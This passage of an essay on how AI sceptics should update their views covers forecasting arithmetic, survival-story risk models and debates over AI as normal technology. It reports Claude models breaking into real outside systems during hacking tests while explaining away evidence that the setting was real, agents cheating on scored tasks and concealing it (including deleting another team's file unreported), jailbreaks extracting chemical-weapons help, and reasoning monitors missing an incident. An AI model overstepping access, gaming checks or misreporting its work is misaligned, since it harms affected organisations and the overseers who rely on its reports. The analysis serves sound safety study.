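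This result comes from one organisation, whose staff were judging machines that might one day replace them. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. But models that benchmarks rate as equal were 17 points apart, which means the benchmarks omit something employers care about. Within days of this result, Claude and Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, so the same family of models can do historic mathematics and still write a research report that a manager would reject.

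### How far should a sceptic move?

Suppose that a sceptic is 90% sure of a view on which each of three milestones has only a 10% chance of happening by now. A rival view, to which she gives the other 10%, gives each milestone a 70% chance. All three happen. If they are independent, her confidence in the sceptical view should become:

*(0.9 × 0.1³) / (0.9 × 0.1³ + 0.1 × 0.7³) = 0.0009 / 0.0352 ≈ 3%*

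She would get there in stages, falling to 56% after the first milestone, 16% after the second and 3% after the third.

Real milestones aren't independent. Olympiad medals, solved open problems and high programming scores all owe something to the same advance, training models on answers that a computer can check. Once the first of them had happened, even a sceptic should have expected more. Suppose that after the first milestone the sceptical view gives each of the others 50%, and the rival view gives each 90%:

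*(0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5²) / (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5² + 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.9²) = 0.0225 / 0.0792 ≈ 28%*

If the three were really a single event under three names, she should stop at 56%.

She also has to count what didn't happen. Suppose there was a fourth milestone, such as a model that meets Epoch's standard for its staff, and the sceptical view gave it a 10% chance and the other view 70%, whatever happened with the other three. Its absence is three times as likely on the sceptical view (90% against 30%), so it raises her confidence in that view back up from 28% to about 54%. It matters to choose the milestones in advance, because a person who picks them afterwards can get almost any answer by listing only the theorems or only the robots.

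The calculation also applies only to someone whose view made the milestones unlikely. Searle's argument is compatible with a computer giving perfect answers, so the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is no evidence against it. But if a sceptic now says that her view never ruled out such proofs, that view also gave her less reason than she may have thought to be calm about what machines might do.

### What failed and what held up

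Sceptics did worst when they forecast that AI would fail at well-defined intellectual tasks with checkable answers. AI succeeded at Olympiad problems, open conjectures, exams and programming contests earlier than they had forecast, in some cases by decades. The least accurate sceptics often had excellent general forecasting records and reasoned that large changes are rare.

Sceptics did much better at forecasting physical work. Brooks's forecasts about care robots and household robots have held up so far, and he told Marcus that no deployed humanoid robot was even 1% as productive as a person. Sceptics were also right to reject the shortest timelines for general AI, from Simon's to Musk's.

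Forecasts of slow economic change have also held up, and Todd agrees with the sceptics on this. He and most other forecasters expected no large effect on national income or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Companies need time to reorganise around any new tool, so a sceptic could be badly wrong about what AI can do and still be right about next year's economy. But these forecasts are mostly about delay, and we can't tell a long delay from a short one until AI can do the work.

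## What a calibrated sceptic should still worry about

A calibrated sceptic doubts that AI will become general, but only as strongly as the forecasting record allows. Suppose she gives general AI a 5% chance of arriving within 20 years, and thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does. Multiplying the two gives her risk:

*0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5%*

If the sceptics' misses on mathematics and programming persuade her to raise the first figure to 30%, the risk becomes 3%.

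The second figure, the chance of catastrophe if very capable AI arrives, matters just as much, and people disagree about it more. In the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week debate, the sceptical group's forecasts implied about 0.13% and the concerned group's about 23%. With a 5% chance of arrival, the overall risk would be between 0.0065% and 1.15%. A sceptic who wants to defend a low estimate would do better to argue about the second figure, since events have been pushing the first one up.

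### One chance in 200

Even a 0.5% risk can be worth spending money to reduce, because the loss would be so large. If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people alive, a 0.5% chance of it would mean 40 million deaths on average. If $10 billion of safety research cut that risk by a hundredth, from 0.5% to 0.495%, it would save 400,000 lives on average, at $25,000 each. American regulators often approve safety rules that cost millions of dollars for each life saved.

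But such calculations can justify almost anything. Suppose a stranger promises to prevent a trillion deaths if you give him your wallet. If you think there is one chance in a billion that he is telling the truth, handing it over saves a thousand lives on average. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, and most people keep the wallet and conclude that something is wrong with the calculation.

One chance in 200 isn't that kind of number, though. Spread over 20 years, it comes to about one in 4,000 a year, which is more likely than the once-in-10,000-years storm that the Dutch built sea defences to withstand along the most populous part of their coast. Engineers can estimate the odds of a flood from records of past storms, but the sceptic guessed her 5% and 10%. The "hundredth" is an even worse guess, because nobody knows whether $10 billion would remove a hundredth of the risk, a tenth or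 none. Some safety research might increase the risk by making powerful AI easier to sell.

So the sum can't determine how much to spend, but it does show that a low probability isn't enough reason to spend nothing. A sceptic who rounds her estimate of the risk down to zero is guessing too. She can depend less on these guesses by favouring work that would be useful even if general AI never came, such as ways to keep a program within its permissions. Some work also has to start before the danger is certain, because preparing may take longer than the warning allows.

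### Four ways to survive

Most arguments about extinction ask how AI might destroy humanity. Three philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, ask instead what would have to go right over the next few thousand years. They count as destruction not only extinction but also a drastic, lasting fall in population, or a world in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. They describe four "survival stories":

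1. Technical plateau: the science is too hard, and nobody ever builds AI powerful enough to destroy humanity.
2. Cultural plateau: people could build it, but humanity bans the research.
3. Alignment: very powerful AI exists, but destroying humanity wouldn't serve its goals.
4. Oversight: some powerful AI does have dangerous goals, but people reliably detect it and disable it.

They find a problem with each story. A technical plateau would have to persist despite enormous investment and AI that helps to improve AI. Ruling out superintelligence might not be enough, because millions of systems at about the human level, running much of the economy and many weapons, could also be dangerous. A ban would require rival countries to give up a lucrative race. Alignment is difficult because AI systems would compete with people for resources, and because companies will train them to advance one group's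 interests against another's. Oversight would have to work for thousands of years. Even if the yearly risk of failure were only 0.1%, the chance of avoiding failure for 1,000 years would be about 37%.

They combine the stories by comparing them to four biased coins. Humanity tosses each coin after the first only if the one before it lands tails, and is destroyed only if all four land tails. The chance of destruction is therefore the product of the four chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier stories have failed.

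| Imagined forecaster | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in bans | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist's confidence is unreasonable and put the risk at 5% or more. Someone who is 80% sure of a plateau of either kind must be at least 75% sure that alignment or oversight would work if AI did not plateau, or her estimate of the risk will exceed 5%.

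A sceptic who is 95% sure of a technical plateau and gives each of the other stories 50% gets 0.05 × 0.5³, or about 0.6%, close to the figure this section began with. But her 95% has to hold for thousands of years. Cappelen and colleagues point out that doubts about scaling and the supply of training data are mostly doubts about the next few decades, so a timeline sceptic can't claim that much confidence. Their definition of a plateau also requires that AI never become powerful enough to let terrorists destroy humanity, and an argument that AI can't be general doesn't establish that.

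### What the critics said

Svarc argues in *Defending Alignment* that conflict between AI and people doesn't have to end in destruction. Nation states favour their own citizens and often come into conflict, but that alone is a poor reason to expect them to wipe out humanity. Wanting some power is also different from wanting as much as possible. Svarc writes that a father needs some power to look after his children, but getting more isn't always the best thing he could do.

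Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied that states deter one another because their strengths are comparable, and that people might have no way to deter a far stronger AI. They added that the argument from power-seeking needed to lower the chance of alignment by only a few percentage points. A reduction that small would barely change the strong optimist's view by itself, so their case depends on several such considerations adding up.

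The philosopher Leonard Dung objects that the list of stories may be incomplete. For instance, many rival AI systems might keep one another in check even if people controlled none of them. If the list leaves out ways to survive, the method overestimates the risk, so Dung treats its result as an upper limit. Arguments like Carlsmith's, which describe one route to disaster, give a lower limit because they leave out other routes. Cappelen and colleagues accepted the point and were happy to add a fifth story, but they doubted that they had missed much. They wrote that if you know the usual reasons why a friend might skip a party, you can estimate fairly well whether he will come. This comparison makes their method seem more reliable than it is, because people have experience of friends skipping parties but none of a civilisation living with superintelligence.

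In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) shows how much the unknown stories matter. The moderate optimist puts the risk at 6.25%. One further story with a 50% chance of success would halve that to about 3.1%, and four would cut it to 0.39%. Since nobody knows how many such stories there are, Grossi doubts that anyone can give a sound figure.

He also argues that the risk could be higher than 6.25%, because oversight of powerful AI would probably rely on other AI, which wouldn't be trustworthy if alignment had failed. Allowing for this raises the figure to about 9.4%. This second argument is less convincing because Cappelen and colleagues had asked how likely oversight is to work *if* alignment fails, so a careful forecaster should already have taken the untrustworthy AI into account.

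The method is more useful for finding where two people disagree than for measuring the risk, and it also shows how their priorities should differ. Someone who expects a ban might try to use accidents to win support for it. Someone who expects alignment to save us should consider treating AI systems well. Even if the sceptic is right about capability and a technical plateau saves us, there is still work to do. Cappelen and colleagues write that safety research should then turn to less dramatic risks, such as systems that misfire, the spread of misinformation, and people losing skills because they rely on machines.

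### Break-ins during tests

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission during tests of the models' hacking ability. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and real computers installed it. Another model attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name. A third broke into outside accounts but stopped when it concluded they were real. The fourth incident, which Anthropic has examined less closely, involved an early version of an older model.

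Anthropic first explained the incidents as operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It changed its mind after further experiments, in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and changed the evidence it saw to test whether it would act differently. When they made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that would get in the way of its task.

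In a simulated repeat of that incident, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time. They always said first, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so the result may not show what they would do in a real one.

These incidents still fell far short of a takeover. In each run, a single copy of a model pursued its assigned task, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goals beyond the task. The models also lacked the safeguards in customers' versions. A search of about 481 million records found no other case as serious. Anthropic is assessing its own products, but it has given the independent evaluator METR access to investigate.

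LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes for the July break-in at Hugging Face, and a proper sandbox would have prevented these incidents too. But they also would not have happened if the models had stopped when they should have. Like Wiener's bottle factory, the models did damage by pursuing what people had asked for. A sceptic who thinks the models understand nothing has no reason to be reassured by that, because a system with no grasp of what is real may be more reckless.

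For anyone who relies on supervision, the type of monitor matters. In Anthropic's tests, a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

Other tests suggest that the problem isn't limited to one company's faulty setup. The British government's AI Security Institute gave hacking tasks to five leading models. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). In August, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) reported that agents built on both companies' models had taken unauthorised actions online during a British evaluation.

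### Cheating on ordinary jobs

Agents also cheat on work more ordinary than hacking tests. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat by finding a shortcut that satisfies the scoring without properly doing the job. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

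Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. One of the most capable models had the lowest rate, so cheating need not get worse as AI improves. But 0.8% is still one run in 125, so a company that gave its agents thousands of similar jobs a day would have many cases of cheating to find.

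It is less certain whether cheating on small jobs predicts anything worse. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that it does. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA mentions some experimental support for this view, an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

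Gray Swan also tests models against deliberate misuse. When its attackers tried to get help with chemical weapons, 1.4% of attempts got past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards and 5.7% got past Gemini 4 Neon's. Getting an answer is very different from building a weapon, but a real attacker can try more than once.

### Persuasion and misplaced trust

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Bender may be right that a language model means nothing by its words, but those words still persuaded people to donate. The result should worry a sceptic more about fraud and propaganda than about takeover, because many people are already willing to give to a good cause, and talking a guard into opening a door is probably a lot harder.

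People can also be harmed by trusting a machine that nobody designed to persuade them. The hospital-records company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its apparent accuracy came from doctors who had spotted the illness themselves. The tool was far simpler than a language model, but believing its test results still caused harm.

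Better models don't necessarily leave fewer errors unnoticed. Suppose a system gets 10% of its answers wrong and its users catch 90% of those errors. Then 1% of its answers are wrong and go unnoticed. If a new version gets only 2% wrong, but users have relaxed and catch only 20% of the errors, the figure rises to 1.6%.

### Catastrophe by accumulation

So far these harms are limited, but the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that limited harms could add up to a catastrophe. She calls a risk decisive if one abrupt event, such as a nuclear war, would do the damage, and accumulative if many smaller failures gradually weaken a society until it can't survive a shock it would once have withstood.

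Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, explains the idea by comparing it to a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. For a long time, a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so nothing seemed wrong and no failure prompted stricter rules. Once reserves were low enough, the connections that had protected the banks could spread a shock through the whole system.

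Something similar could happen with AI that is far from general. Power companies, hospitals and ministries might all come to rely on a few models and lay off the people who know how to manage without them. Each decision would save money and look safe. An attack or a hidden fault could then disable the models everywhere in the same week.

Vredenburgh concludes that a technical plateau wouldn't protect us from this kind of risk. Cappelen and colleagues replied that their model already covers it, because if weak AI systems led to extinction over several centuries, they wouldn't call that a technical plateau. The reply saves their model, but it also means that to be confident of a plateau, a sceptic would have to show that AI will never help to bring about such a collapse, which no theorem about computers shows.

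The weak step in Kasirzadeh's argument is the last one, from a fragile society to an existential catastrophe. Societies have recovered from financial crises and much worse. The theory is also hard to test, because a fragile system looks much like a healthy one before the tipping point. A sceptic could reasonably think accumulated harms are very unlikely to cause extinction and still worry that they could cause a disaster on the scale of a banking crash.

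Cautious rules may not catch the problem either. The precautionary principle says, roughly, that nobody should adopt a policy with a serious enough chance of very great harm. Vredenburgh points out that each new use of AI adds only a little risk, so an official who judges them one at a time will approve them all, even though their combined risk might be reason to refuse. She thinks stress tests are more promising. Since the financial crisis, central banks have used them to check how banks would cope with sudden shocks. A hospital could similarly practise working for a day without its AI systems to learn how fragile it is before anything goes wrong.

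### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed the most complete safety programme based on the view that AI's effects will be slow. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, sets it out. They call AI "normal" to reject the idea that it is a separate species that will act by itself and perhaps become superintelligent. Normal technologies can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet among them. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), adds that normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable either.

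Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main limits on AI's economic impact lie outside the technology itself. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and then people and organisations have to change how they work, which is usually the slowest part. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and production lines around electricity. Testing and regulation slow adoption further where mistakes can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, however fast it improves in the laboratory, and the economic record so far supports them.

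They also predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. These predictions about capability look shakier. AI agents have since topped a forecasting tournament, and AI did much better than Hackenburg's canvassers at persuading people to donate to charity. Both results count against the predictions, but neither quite refutes them. The forecasting prediction was about teams of trained forecasters, and someone who donates to charity isn't clearly acting against her own interests.

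"AI as Normal Technology" bases its ranking of risks on the limits it sees for AI. If AI is a normal technology, the paper argues, the most important risks are systemic, such as entrenched discrimination, lost jobs, inequality, concentrated power, mass surveillance and damage to the press and democracy. It considers catastrophic misalignment the most speculative danger, because a company wouldn't put a system in charge of anything important until it had done well in less important roles. On this view, a machine that pursued its instructions to absurd lengths would fail early, when it could do little damage.

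The events of 2026 support this only in part. The reckless behaviour came to light in tests, before anyone had put those models in charge of a power station. But the models' actions during those tests reached real companies, and Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe.

### Resilience and its limits

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think that controlling the models will be enough. They would put much of the defence where attacks land, for example in email filters, because a model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's. They also oppose a policy of keeping powerful AI in a few hands. It gets harder to enforce as costs fall, it gives those few a great deal of power, and one leaked model can defeat it.

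Sceptics prefer resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. It appeals largely because people who disagree about the future of AI can agree on it. Backups, quick software repairs and staff who can work without the machines are useful whether the next attacker is a teenager, a foreign army or an AI agent. But humanity can't recover from extinction, so resilience suits someone who thinks the worst realistic outcome is survivable and will seem inadequate to someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 23%.

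In November 2026 the two restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They sort opinions by whether people take AI's potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles to its effects seriously. Many AI executives accept the potential but ignore the obstacles, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who want above all to slow the technology down. Other people see the obstacles clearly but treat today's professions and institutions as fixed, and want AI to fit around them.

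Kapoor and colleagues want to take both AI enthusiasts and sceptics seriously. In medicine, for example, an enthusiast says that AI will soon cure nearly every disease, and a sceptic answers that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether trials could be made faster. For safety, they want a broad set of defences in which alignment is only one part, and they call resilience the most neglected part.

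They expect a manageable transition mainly because institutions are slow, yet they also want to speed some of those institutions up. Faster drug trials seem well worth having, but removing each obstacle also removes some of the delay that made their forecast reassuring.

Their view also depends on whether AI can automate AI research, since a laboratory that improved its models this way would need little cooperation from the outside world, which moves slowly. Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility seriously and have started to test it. In their first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that leading agents produced. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing performance gap between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones, which fits Epoch AI's finding that no model met the standard Epoch sets for its own staff.

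Critics doubt that the obstacles will last. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens argues that governance and alignment are urgent, and thinks the 2025 essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may explain its popularity, but it isn't evidence against the essay.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whose views Prospect contrasts with Narayanan and Kapoor's, raises a better objection. He says researchers are already catching AI systems in lies. If a system can deceive the people who test it, a good record in minor roles is poor evidence that it is safe in major ones, and Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason for discounting misalignment fails. The British finding that most models wouldn't admit to cheating gives this objection some weight.

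Obstacles to adopting AI also slow careful people more than careless ones. A hospital has to test a new system before using it, but a fraudster doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that defenders will have AI too. That is probably enough for email filters, but it is less reassuring for the hospital, whose defensive software may have to go through the same slow approvals.

### What should change a sceptic's mind

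A sceptic can avoid some of the trouble with Etzioni's warning signs by writing down now what would make her more or less worried about each risk.

| Risk | Does it need general AI? | Present evidence | What should raise concern | What should lower it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by an autonomous system | It needs great capability in several fields, perhaps short of full generality | Models broke into real systems during tests, while pursuing the tasks they were given | Independent testers find a model that copies itself elsewhere and avoids shutdown | Several more capable generations take no unauthorised actions, even in tests they can't tell from real use |
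| AI that rapidly improves AI | No, but it could produce general AI | Reviewers rejected agents' research papers | Reviewers accept papers that agents wrote without help on open-ended questions | Agents keep failing at such work while their benchmark scores rise |
| Reckless or dishonest agents | No | Cheating in 0.8% to 62.8% of runs, depending on the model | Cheating becomes more common in more capable models or more important jobs | Audits of real work, as well as tests, find almost none |
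| Deliberate misuse | No | Attackers seeking help with chemical weapons got past two leading models in 1.4% and 5.7% of attempts | Investigators trace a serious attack to help from AI | Skilled testers fail after many attempts |
| Persuasion and fraud | No | AI beat debate champions and professional canvassers | AI gets many people to act against their own interests outside experiments | The effects shrink or fade quickly in ordinary life |
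| Misplaced trust | No | A hospital tool missed two-thirds of sepsis cases | Users stop checking faster than errors become rarer | Audits find fewer unnoticed errors, not just fewer errors |
| Accumulated fragility | No | Little direct evidence, though financial crises are a precedent | Hospitals, banks or power companies can't get through a drill without their AI systems | They pass such drills as their use of AI grows |
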